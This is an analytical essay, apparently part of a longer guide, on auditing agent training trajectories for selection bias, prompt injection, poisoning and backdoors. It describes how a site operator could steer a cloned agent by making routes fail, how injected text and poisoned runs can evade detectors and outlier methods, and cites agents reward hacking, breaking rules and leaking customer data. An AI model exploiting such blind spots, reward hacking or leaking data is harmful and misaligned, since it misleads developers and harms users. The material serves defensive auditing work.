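In this example, the teacher compares offers in 70% of all runs, whether or not the page works. Among the kept runs, it compares offers in 72% of those where the page worked and in none of those where it was down. If the shop's home page gives some early sign of the fault, such as slow loading, the student will learn to stop comparing offers whenever it sees that sign, though the teacher never followed such a rule.

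The filter also removes the evidence that the comparison page usually fails. The page loaded perfectly in every kept run where the teacher compared offers, so an auditor could read all 5,500 kept trajectories without learning about the failures.

### When the kept runs are enough

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, worked out when selected data still reveal how one quantity depends on another. They call a conditional distribution $P(y \mid x)$ recoverable if any two models that fit the causal graph and produce the same selected data must also agree on $P(y \mid x)$. They prove that this holds if and only if $Y$ is independent of $S$ given $X$. For a cloned agent, $Y$ is the action and $X$ is the observation, so the condition is

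$$A \perp S \mid O, \quad \text{in which case} \quad P(a \mid o) = P(a \mid o, S=1).$$

The kettle runs fail the condition because the teacher's choice affects the result, which in turn affects whether the developer keeps the run. A different shop could have produced the same file. If the teacher there bought the first offer in 49% of runs, and both routes succeeded 55% of the time, the developer would again keep about 2,700 runs that bought the first offer and 2,800 that took the other route, out of 10,000. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar pair of models in their proof, and conclude that neither more data nor a better method can recover the distribution without further assumptions.

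The condition holds if the developer selects runs only by what the teacher had seen before it acted. Dropping every task written in German, or every run that started on a particular site, changes the mix of pages but not what the student learns to do on the pages that remain. But the teacher's earlier actions determine which pages it reaches later in a run, so a developer who drops all runs that ended on an error page is also selecting by action.

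Bareinboim and colleagues note that some comparisons survive even when retention depends on the outcome. If each route's success rate is the same on two kinds of page, filtering doesn't change the ratio between the odds of taking a route on one kind and on the other. Say the teacher buys the first offer on 60% of pages that label it "recommended" and on 30% of pages that don't. The odds are 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. If filtering changes the shares to 77% and 49%, the ratio of the odds is still 3.5. An auditor with only the kept trajectories could therefore measure how strongly the label influenced the teacher, if there is good reason to think that the label didn't affect either route's chance of success.

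Randomising an experiment doesn't remove selection bias. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) gives the example of a drug trial that recruits severely ill patients with probability 70% and mildly ill ones with probability 30%. If the population has equal numbers of each, 70% of participants are severely ill, even when the drug is assigned to them at random. An auditor who reruns the teacher on an altered page should therefore count every rerun, including the failures.

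### Weighting the runs that remain

If the developer knows how often the filter keeps each kind of run, inverse-probability weighting can undo the distortion. Each kept run counts as one divided by its chance of being kept. Let $n_a$ be the number of kept runs in which the teacher took action $a$ after some observation, and let $k_a$ be the share of such runs that the filter kept. The estimate of the teacher's behaviour is

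$$\hat{P}(a \mid o) = \frac{n_a / k_a}{\sum_{a'} n_{a'} / k_{a'}}.$$

The 2,800 runs that compared offers count as $2{,}800 / 0.4 = 7{,}000$, and the 2,700 that bought the first offer count as $2{,}700 / 0.9 = 3{,}000$. The estimated share that bought the first offer is then 30%, which is correct. A developer can apply the same weights in training by multiplying each run's loss by $1/k_a$.

An auditor can't work out the retention rates of 0.4 and 0.9 from the kept runs alone. The auditor also needs the rejected runs, counts of those runs by action, or a filter whose retention rates are already known. The total number of runs gives only a range for how often the teacher bought the first offer. If 10,000 runs produced the 5,500 in the file, the auditor can conclude only that the teacher bought it between 2,700 and 7,200 times, depending on what it did in the missing 4,500.

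Keeping a small random sample of failures solves most of this problem. Bareinboim and colleagues show that outside data can make a distribution recoverable. In this case, the useful outside fact is how often runs succeed, and the formula becomes

$$P(a \mid o) = \sum_r P(a \mid o, r, S=1)\,P(r \mid o),$$

where $r$ is success or failure. It needs some kept runs of each kind. If the developer keeps a tenth of the failures, about 420 of those 450 runs compared offers and 30 bought the first one. The share of first-offer purchases is then $0.55 \times 0.491 + 0.45 \times 0.067 = 0.30$.

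Weighting becomes unreliable when the filter keeps very few runs of some kind. If comparing offers succeeded only 1% of the time, 70 kept runs would have to represent 7,000, and any quirk in them would get a hundred times the weight in the student's training. Weighting also can't restore behavior that the filter removed completely. No kept run shows what the teacher did after the comparison page failed, so the student can't learn how to respond from the kept runs, however those runs are weighted.

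Regression is an alternative when an unselected dataset is available. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) describes a method that fits a model to the selected data, uses it to predict outcomes for the unselected data, and fits a second model to those predictions. Hafer and Marx report that it clearly outperformed inverse-probability weighting in earlier work. Those results concern continuous quantities, such as a price, and may not apply to an agent's choice between links.

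A developer may reasonably object that the filter is supposed to favour whatever succeeds. If buying the first offer were simply the better method, restoring the teacher's 30% would make the student worse. The developer therefore needs to know how often each route would have succeeded without interference. Suppose comparing offers would succeed 90% of the time in a shop whose page worked. Weighting those runs by $0.9/0.4$ and leaving the others unchanged again gives 30%, this time because both routes would succeed equally often without interference. But only new runs in a repaired shop could establish the 90%.

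### Runs that succeed by luck

Filters can also mislead a student without any tampering, because some runs succeed by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies models that learn to predict the teacher's action from the current state and a desired return (the total reward of a run). When a developer asks such a model for a high return, it does what the teacher did in runs that achieved it, so it acts much like a clone trained only on successful runs.

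In their simplest example, a teacher picks one of three actions at random. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A clone of those runs earns on average

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17,$$

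although it could have earned 1 every time. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the losing gambles would still be missing.

Paster and colleagues also tested the board game Connect Four. The opponent played perfectly except that it failed to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the recorded games came from a strong player and half from one that always played in the rightmost column, which won only when the opponent failed to block. If the strong player won nearly every game and the other won a fifth, about one in six winning games were lucky. The third test was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random.

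Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of similar runs. The table compares it with return conditioning and conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of copying successful runs. The best possible score on each task is 1.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
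| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful. The paper's text reports that return conditioning achieved no more than 0.2 in this game, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than all three. In the game 2048, training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned model.

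ESPER depends on a condition that Paster and colleagues prove. A model trained this way can reliably achieve a goal $z$ if and only if

$$p(s_t \mid h_t) = p(s_t \mid h_t, I(\tau)=z),$$

where $s_t$ is the next state, $h_t$ is everything that happened up to and including the last action, and $I(\tau)$ is the label that says which goal the run achieved. In other words, the label must not help anyone predict how the environment responds. Success fails this test in the kettle runs. The comparison page loads 40% of the time across all runs but 100% of the time in the kept runs that tried to use it. An auditor who has the rejected runs can make the same comparison for any page or tool.

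To find labels that pass, ESPER sorts the runs into clusters by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1}, I)\right].$$

The first term rewards clusters that help predict the teacher's actions, while the second penalises clusters that help a separate model predict the environment's next state. The weights $\beta$ balance the two. ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster and trains the agent on that average. In the gambling example, a cluster could hold all the runs that took the bad gamble, and its average return of −2.5 would show that the gamble loses on average. The method needs the losing runs and a good model of the environment, which would be hard to build for the live web. Paster and colleagues also warn that training can be sensitive to its settings.

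### From luck to an adversary

The lapses in Connect Four were random, and the researchers set their rate. Paster and colleagues remark that other agents will probably be the greatest source of randomness in the real world. The owner of another agent or a website can choose the odds. Those odds affect a filter based on success in the same way, no matter who set them or why.

This step from chance to an adversary is an inference that the arithmetic supports, but none of the studies discussed here tested an attacker who influenced a cloned agent only by deciding which of its teacher's runs succeeded. The nearest evidence is SCAB, an attack in which a game opponent lost on purpose whenever the learner made the wanted move, but that learner was maximising reward rather than learning from filtered records. A shop that made runs fail on purpose would also lose some sales, since 4,200 of the runs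 end without a purchase, unless it broke the page only for visitors it recognised as agents.

ESPER would give little protection against such a shop. Its averaging exposes actions that succeed occasionally but are bad overall. In the kettle runs, however, comparing offers really does succeed 40% of the time and buying the first offer succeeds 90% of the time, so the averages themselves reflect the shop's influence.

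### What filters gain and what they remove

Filters that check how an agent worked, as well as whether it succeeded, can produce better students. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, used a language model to score every turn of a run for goal alignment $g$, efficiency $e$, use of information $i$ and checking of results $v$. The score for turn $t$ is

$$s^{(t)} = g_t\,(0.4\,e_t + 0.4\,i_t + 0.2\,v_t),$$

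and a run's score is the average over its turns. In one run with a perfect result, the agent spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer, and the run scored 0.38. Wu and colleagues report that a minimum score of 0.60 filtered out 21.2% "lucky passes", apparently as a share of the runs that had passed on their results alone.

They then collected about 20,000 runs and trained three models on 5,000 successful ones, choosing them either at random or by the highest process scores. The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 229, that each model passed at least once in three attempts. (The paper doesn't label these figures as counts, but as percentages they would put the largest student above every leading model it tested.)

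| Student | Before training | Random successful runs | Runs with the best process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 26 | 34 | 44 |
| 30 billion | 44 | 57 | 73 |
| 80 billion | 52 | 67 | 86 |

Part of the gain may be circular, because passing the test also required a good process score from the same grader. But the average task score, which measures only results and safety, was also 0.08 to 0.09 higher than with random selection for all three students.

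Because this filter averages scores over turns, it can pass a run that contains a harmful turn. Suppose that 11 turns of a run score 0.8 and one turn, in which the agent leaks an address, scores 0. The run's average is 0.73, above the 0.65 that Wu and colleagues required for training data. Since the grader scores each turn separately, an auditor can ask for every run's lowest score as well as its average.

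A process score could also weaken or strengthen selection by the environment. Suppose the grader rejected half of the successful runs that bought the first offer, because those runs ignored other offers. Their share would then be 33% instead of 49%. A grader that gave more weight to efficiency might instead score those runs higher because they are short.

Other results are less favourable to filtering. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) started with 67,074 runs of a coding agent, of which 32,161 had solved their task. Han trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different selections of these runs and measured its loss on held-out runs rather than its solve rate, because models of that size solve almost none of these tasks. With 500 training runs, choosing only successful ones (loss 0.479) was no better than choosing at random (0.474). Doubling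 the random selection to 1,000 runs cut the loss by 12.6%.

On test runs in the top tenth by Han's quality score, the student trained on 2,000 runs selected by that score had a 3.6% lower loss than the one trained on 2,000 random runs, a statistically significant difference. On ordinary test runs the two students had the same loss, 0.394, and on the lowest-scoring ones the student trained on selected runs did worse, at 0.427 against 0.419. The score mainly penalises runs in which the agent hits an error and tries something similar again. A student that has seen few such runs would naturally be worse at predicting them, although Han didn't test whether it would also recover from errors less often.

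*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares filtering by behaviour with filtering by outcome. Behaviour-only filtering gave the higher overall score, 30.66 against 26.13. The agent trained on outcome-filtered runs improved its target model in 8 of 12 settings, compared with 7 for the other agent, but it never completed a training run in two settings.

Bin and colleagues warn that keeping only successful runs can remove examples of the diagnosis, rollback and repair that an agent needs. It can also remove examples of caution. If a teacher model abandons a purchase because the checkout page looks suspicious, it fails the task, and the student is never trained on that refusal. Some of the runs that are kept may involve cheating. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) notes that some successful runs rely on leaked answers or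 get around the task's restrictions. An audit that Bin and colleagues cite found that 16% of tasks across five benchmarks for terminal agents were open to reward hacking.

Developers have tried several ways to keep useful mistakes. *VeriGraph* (2026) kept a small share of runs with errors that the agent later overcame. *GeoDisaster* (2026) warns that imitating a successful run can also teach the rule violations in it, so it replaced each faulty action with a corrected one. *ReTerm* (2026) had a teacher take over after a student's failed attempts, which produced about 10,000 recoveries. It deleted most of the teacher's instructions before training, so the training data is missing a cause of the kind described in the previous section. It also kept only recoveries that passed the task's final check, so an outsider who could influence that check could still affect which recoveries the student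 learned from.

### The counts to demand

An auditor should ask how many runs the developer started, how many each stage of the filter dropped, and how these counts break down by site, tool and action. For the kettle runs, the breakdown by action would look like this.

| Stage | Compared offers | Bought the first offer | Share that bought the first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
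| Dropped for a page or tool error | 4,200 | 0 | 0% |
| Dropped for a failed purchase | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| Kept | 2,800 | 2,700 | 49% |

The totals alone would look ordinary. The developer kept 55% of the runs, while 48% of the runs in Han's data succeeded, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* reports retention rates of 42% and 56% under two collection methods. Only the breakdown shows the problem, which is that every page error occurred in a run that compared offers.

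The number of runs started should include the ones that crashed or that the software restarted. If a pipeline retries after a timeout without logging it, a page that fails when the agent takes a particular route leaves no rejected run to count. In *RSI-Prime*, a supervising program resumes interrupted runs and logs its interventions separately from the agent's actions, so an auditor could count them. The breakdown by action should cover choices that could benefit someone, such as which seller the agent chose, whether it accepted an extra charge and whether it sent data elsewhere. An auditor needs the same counts for a safety filter as for any other stage, since the filter's choices could carry a signal into the student.

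Some differences in retention rate will arise by chance. With 100 runs in each of two groups and a retention rate near 50%, a gap of 14 points or more appears about one time in twenty even if the filter treats both groups alike. An auditor who compares dozens of sites should expect a few such gaps and look first at the large ones that favour whoever controls the site. The rejected runs can then help the auditor tell whether the agent made a mistake or the page failed, but not whether anyone intended the failure.

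If the developer deleted the rejected runs but kept the totals, the auditor can still report a range, such as the 27% to 72% for first-offer purchases. Without the totals, the auditor can learn almost nothing from the file about the teacher's behaviour, except that it took each route at least sometimes.

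## Inspect the records singly and as a whole

After learning how many runs each filter removed, an auditor inspects the runs themselves. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the fewest resources, because their findings narrow the search. A program can go through every action in 50,000 runs in minutes. Having a language model read the same runs costs money, comparing groups of runs takes an analyst's time, and tracing a behaviour back to the records it was learned from requires a trained model.

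### Check the actions, whatever caused them

Some actions are unwanted no matter why the teacher took them. If a teacher that was asked to buy a kettle sends the customer's address to a stranger, the developer shouldn't train on that step, whether the cause was planted text, a confusing form or the teacher's own mistake. The auditor can look for such actions without knowing how an attack might work. A short program can list every outside destination that received data, every purchase that doesn't match the user's request and every change to a permission or password.

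A list of addresses would probably have exposed the leaks in Boisvert and colleagues' web data, where the best guardrail model caught only 69% of them.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared fixed rules with a language model's judgment in *Claw-Eval*. They wrote 125 rules about forbidden actions for 86 agent tasks, and a program checked tool calls and server logs against them. In more than 2,000 runs by five models, the program found 27 violations. Gemini 3 Flash read the full transcripts and the grading program's source code but missed 12 of the 27. When the researchers also gave it the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. They report that it sometimes rationalised what the agent had done. The comparison covers only violations of the written rules, so it doesn't measure how many others both methods missed.

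It makes sense to use code for whatever code can decide. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a program checks tool arguments, results and changes to the environment, and a model judges only the cases that depend on what an action meant. That evaluation counts an action only if the agent executed it. An auditor of training data should also count actions that a safety system blocked, because behaviour cloning teaches the student model to issue the command, and the student may later run in an environment that doesn't block it.

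Rules of this kind work only on actions that a program can read. In a dataset of screenshots, an action may be recorded only as a click at certain coordinates, so the auditor needs the page or the shop's order log to find out what the click did. Rules also miss actions that would be fine in another run, such as buying one seller's kettle instead of another's.

### Search what the teacher read for text addressed to an agent

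Searching the observations for instructions to an AI is nearly as easy, but most of the matches will be harmless. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches (43%) as instructions meant for a model. The rest were text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google scanned the same archive and had the same problem. Its teams searched for known patterns, had a model judge whether each passage seemed out of place in its document, and reviewed the results by hand.

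An auditor can follow those steps, but should search the text the teacher received, rather than the raw page. About 70% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. A teacher that worked from screenshots did not receive these, but one that read the page's code may have.

The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. All of those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and agents don't visit pages at random, so a dataset will probably contain either almost no injected text or a lot of it from a few sites. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections themselves, often to keep AI systems away from their content, so a hit doesn't necessarily mean that an outsider broke into the site.

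Most hits will not have changed what the teacher did. In 5,200 trials, 13 models obeyed instructions in a page at most 8% of the time when they read it as plain text, and about 1% or less when its structure was preserved. The auditor should check what the teacher did after each hit. If the teacher read the instruction and carried on with the user's task, the run may be worth keeping, because the student can learn to do the same.

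The search can find only instructions in familiar wording, so it will miss a false product rating or a ticked box.

### Judge the whole run against the user's request

A shop needs a delivery address to complete an order, so a step that sends one looks normal. An auditor can recognise the leak in the kettle run only by comparing that step with the request and the earlier pages, which show that the recipient had no part in the sale.

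*PASTABench* (2026) notes that guard models typically assess each decision independently, which makes it hard to detect a risk that builds up over several harmless-looking actions. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a system that checked single tool calls against hand-written rules missed an attack that split the harm among permitted calls. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models struggled to detect and locate errors that looked plausible step by step, even when given whole runs.

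Judging steps separately also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent. It will then flag a harmless run of 20 steps with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that monitors did worse when they judged a model's reasoning one step at a time than when they read all of it. The stepwise monitors also couldn't see later steps, so false alarms accumulating across steps may explain only part of the difference.

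The judge should read the whole run together with the user's request and the developer's rules, and state which part of the request each important action served. It is safer to leave out the teacher's reasoning, which may contain arguments for the action. Injected text could mislead the judge as well as the teacher. To check for this, the auditor can have the judge review each run again with the page text removed, and inspect the runs where its verdict changes.

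*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested how well models detect unreliable behaviour in agent runs. The researchers collected 31,264 runs and labelled those in which the agent had behaved unreliably, for instance by ignoring an error or changing a file before resolving an ambiguity. Of the runs that passed their task's final check, 9.3% had such a fault. On a test set of 2,646 runs, 391 of them faulty, GPT-5.4 caught 81% of the faulty runs, but only 29% of the runs it flagged were faulty. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, caught the same share after training on labelled runs, and 66% of the runs it flagged were faulty. These figures imply that GPT-5.4 flagged about 35% of the normal runs and the trained Gemma model about 7%.

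The faults were ordinary carelessness, so the rates may not hold for adversarial influence. A language model also wrote the labels. On 300 runs that two people labelled independently, its labels matched the final human verdict 93% of the time, though only 25 of those runs were faulty. On the same 300 runs, giving GPT-5.4 a guide to the types of fault raised its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.29 to 0.56.

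### What a detector's errors mean for a large dataset

A detector that seems accurate on a test set can produce mostly false alarms on a real dataset, because influenced runs are rare. Take 50,000 runs of which 500 are influenced, and a detector that catches 70% of influenced runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags

$$500 \times 0.70 = 350 \quad\text{influenced runs and}\quad 49{,}500 \times 0.01 = 495 \quad\text{ordinary ones.}$$

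Only 41% of the 845 flags are correct, and 150 influenced runs stay in the data. The table applies *OpenClawBench*'s error rates to the same 50,000 runs.

| Detector | Influenced runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Influenced runs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% detection, 1% false alarms | 350 | 495 | 41% | 150 |
| Trained Gemma 3 12B | 407 | About 3,600 | 10% | 93 |
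| GPT-5.4 | 407 | About 17,200 | 2% | 93 |

At ten minutes a run, a person could read the 845 flagged runs in about 140 hours. Reading every run GPT-5.4 flagged would take nearly 3,000 hours.

The 150 runs left after removing the flagged ones could still do harm, since 100 bad samples were enough to do so in Boisvert and colleagues' much smaller retail dataset. Whether 150 would be enough among 50,000 depends on the student and the behaviour.

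An auditor might try to estimate how many influenced runs remain by reading 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs. About 0.3% of the unflagged runs are influenced, so the sample has a 40% chance of containing none of them. An auditor who finds none can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of the unflagged runs, or 490, are influenced.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the two together would miss only 45 influenced runs, though they would raise about 985 false alarms. But both may well miss the same runs, those where the teacher did something that looks ordinary.

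Confirmed cases are often more useful as clues to other cases. Suppose all 500 influenced runs used the same price-comparison tool, which appears in 2,000 runs. The first detector flags 350 of the influenced runs and 15 of the other 1,500. That is 18% of the runs with the tool, compared with 1% of the runs without it. Because of this difference, the auditor knows to search the tool's remaining runs, which include the 150 influenced runs the detector missed.

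### Compare groups of runs

The auditor can make the same comparison without a detector by counting actions. For each site, tool, collection date and collector (the person or machine that recorded the runs), the auditor calculates how often the teacher accepted an extra charge, chose a particular seller or sent data elsewhere. Suppose the teacher bought a protection plan in 12% of 1,000 runs at one shop and in 2% of 1,000 runs at similar shops. The 10-point gap is about nine times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. If the rate at that shop was 2% until 3 March and much higher afterwards, the auditor can compare the stored pages from before and after that date. The change may have an innocent cause, such as a cut in the plan's price.

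Raw rates can mislead when the groups had different tasks. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, faced this problem when they compared 80 models using 27,803 runs from many sources. For each feature of behaviour, they fitted the model

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the feature's value in run $i$ and $\mu$ is a baseline. The other terms are the effects of the task, the software that ran the agent and the underlying model, plus an unexplained remainder. They then subtracted the effects of task and software to see how the models differed. An auditor can use the same equation with an added term for the site or tool, and look at the size of that term.

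Zhao and colleagues discarded software that had run only one model, because they couldn't have separated its effect from the model's. Likewise, if one contractor recorded every run at a shop and worked nowhere else, an auditor can't separate the contractor's influence from the shop's. Zhao and colleagues also split each group of runs at random and dropped features on which the two halves disagreed. That test would help an auditor discard differences that come from a few odd runs. Only 79 of the 318 features passed this test and two others. The study was about differences between models, so it doesn't show how often the method finds tampering.

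Comparing groups works only if the influence reached some groups and not others. If every run used the same compromised search tool from the first day, there is no clean group to compare with.

### Look for features that predict an action too well

If the auditor doesn't know which grouping matters, a program can test many features of the observations, such as phrases, badges or parts of a web address. For each feature $f$ and action $a$, it compares $P(a \mid f)$ with $P(a \mid \text{not } f)$. This comparison would find the innocent-looking campaign code in the descaling-kit example, because the teacher bought the kit on 42.5% of the pages with the code and 5.9% of the others.

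Many ordinary features predict actions just as well. A "sold out" notice, for example, legitimately predicts that the agent will leave the page. Someone has to decide which strong predictors make sense given the users' requests. The check also assumes that the record contains the feature and that the program can extract it, which is harder with screenshots than with text. None of the studies discussed here has tried the check on influenced agent runs.

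### Outlier methods

Outlier methods look for runs that differ from the rest, so the auditor doesn't have to choose an action or feature to check in advance. A common approach converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages these lists over the run and looks for unusual averages. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested three standard methods on 1,000 normal runs and 836 runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three bad steps. For two of the methods, 43% and 45% of the flags were correct. About 46% of the test runs were bad, so random flags would have been correct about as often. For the third method, 86% of the flags were correct, but it missed 43% of the bad runs.

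Averaging causes much of the trouble, since one bad step in a run of 20 contributes only a twentieth of the average. Advani also trained a model that reads the steps in order. It caught 91% of the bad runs, and 94% of its flags were correct. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten.

That model learned what normal runs look like from 5,752 runs known to be good. An auditor who trains it on the suspect dataset may teach it that the influenced runs are normal. The inserted steps also didn't fit the rest of the run, whereas a purchase of the wrong kettle would fit. Outlier methods rely on influenced runs being rare and unusual, and they are neither if a shop steers half of its visitors towards one product.

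### Trace a behaviour to the records that taught it

Training-data attribution starts from something a trained model does and estimates how much each training record contributed to it. One family of methods compares gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model's parameters. For a training record $z$ and an example $z'$ of the unwanted behaviour, a simple score is

$$\text{score}(z, z') = \sum_c \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta_c) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta_c),$$

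where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta_c$ are the parameters at checkpoint $c$. A high score means that training on $z$ would also make the behaviour in $z'$ more likely. The auditor needs a student model, its checkpoints and an example of the behaviour, so attribution can't discover a behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Methods based on a model's internal representations can work very well when the harmful records are distinct. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), one such method picked out 250 harmful examples among 5,000 almost perfectly. These examples were conversations whose harmful content was plain to read, so an auditor's existing word filter or judge might also have found many of them.

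*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used runs from reinforcement learning and got much weaker results. The experiment rewarded a small model for giving a meaningless reply to a meaningless word. In a closely matched earlier setup, removing the rewarded runs and retraining had cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random runs had changed nothing, so the rewarded runs were a real cause. Several attribution methods found the responsible training steps at more than four times the chance rate. But ranking steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well.

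When Nautiyal scored individual runs, five repetitions gave scores between 0.45 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who uses attribution should therefore include a ranking that ignores the behaviour, repeat the analysis and retrain without the suspected records. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) gives another reason to retrain, citing several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples.

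Attribution finds little when the influence is spread thinly across the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines why a model became more likely to give in when users wrongly contradicted it. Removing up to 60,000 training examples that an attribution method had linked to this behaviour didn't reduce it. In earlier work, removing 30,000 examples identified by the same method had reduced a different behaviour by 63%. The researchers found no overt examples of the behaviour in the data, and estimated that a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without weakening the behaviour.

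Those data were pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers, which is closer to behaviour cloning, the behaviour increased less than half as much. The result still shows that a dataset can have an influence that can't be seen in any single record. When it does, the auditor has to test a model trained on the data.

### Two worlds with the same records

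Even with unlimited time and a perfect log, an auditor can't settle some cases from the records alone. Suppose a shop sells two kettles, A and B, and the teacher buys B in 80% of 10,000 runs. The product pages give A 4.1 stars and B 4.8. Those ratings could come from honest customers who found B better, or the shop's operator could have invented them to get rid of B because it is a bad kettle. Either way, the same teacher model sees the same pages, so it produces the same runs with the same probabilities.

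Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities of each possible dataset $D$ in the two worlds. A test $T$ is any procedure that reads the dataset and either raises an alarm or doesn't. Since $P_1 = P_2$,

$$P_1\big(T(D) = \text{alarm}\big) = P_2\big(T(D) = \text{alarm}\big).$$

A test that flags the dishonest shop 90% of the time must therefore also flag the honest one 90% of the time. Recording more runs doesn't help, and neither does using a more capable judge, unless the judge has information about the kettles that isn't in the file. An auditor who put the chance of tampering at 5% before reading the records should still put it at 5% afterwards.

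The raw logs would have been enough to resolve the stripped-banner case. Here the logs are already complete, but they don't show whether the ratings are true. A student cloned from either file learns to buy B equally often, which helps customers if the ratings are true and harms them if the ratings are false.

The conclusion is this strict only if the two distributions match exactly. In general, a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than the total variation distance between $P_1$ and $P_2$, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of datasets. If the invented ratings differ even slightly from honest ones, a large enough dataset may reveal the difference.

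### Backdoors as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, made a related argument about image classifiers. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to call it a cat. They also found that a picture of a tennis ball worked as a trigger for the label "tennis ball" in a model trained on unaltered data. They concluded that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing separates a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature. They offer examples rather than a formal proof like the one above, but the examples show how easily an attacker could exploit the lack of a distinction.

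Every defence must therefore assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common assumptions:

- Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representations.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size.
- Poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean ones.
- The clean data contain features common enough, and informative enough, for a model to do well without relying on rare ones.

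An attacker who knows which of the first three a defender relies on can design an attack that violates it. The fourth is unrealistic for many datasets, because rare examples often matter for accuracy.

Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with that feature when $k$ training examples contain it. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

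$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than any other equally common feature when strength is measured at a chosen fraction of the number of poisoned examples. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's. They also assume that a model's output is roughly a sum of separate contributions from its training examples.

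For each experiment, they estimated those contributions by training 100,000 small models, each on a random subset of the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The strength measure identified the poisoned examples well in seven of eight attacks. It failed in the eighth because the trigger was so common that more examples no longer made a difference, but it worked there too once they trained on smaller subsets. In one attack, removing the highest-scoring tenth of the data raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 20% to 85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points.

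Nobody could train 100,000 agents for an audit. The assumption also suits agents less well, because a shopping agent should respond strongly to a price or a "sold out" notice. A method that removed the strongest feature from the kettle data might remove the star ratings in both worlds, including the one where they were honest.

### What can break the tie

The two-worlds argument matters only for behaviour that the developer would accept if the teacher had chosen it freely. If B is sending a customer's address to a stranger, the developer will remove it in both worlds. Hu and colleagues point out that an agent with a well-hidden backdoor must still eventually execute a particular command, so checks on its actions can catch what a search for odd text would miss. The harder cases remain, such as a preference for one seller.

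Real attackers also have trouble producing an exact match. The shop's operator would need to invent ratings that match honest ones in number, wording and timing. A seller who controls one listing can't change how the teacher behaves in other shops, so comparisons between shops remain useful. Many existing attempts are crude. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they confirmed. Google also saw little sophistication, although its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But both searched for known phrases, so a careful attacker who avoided them wouldn't appear in either count.

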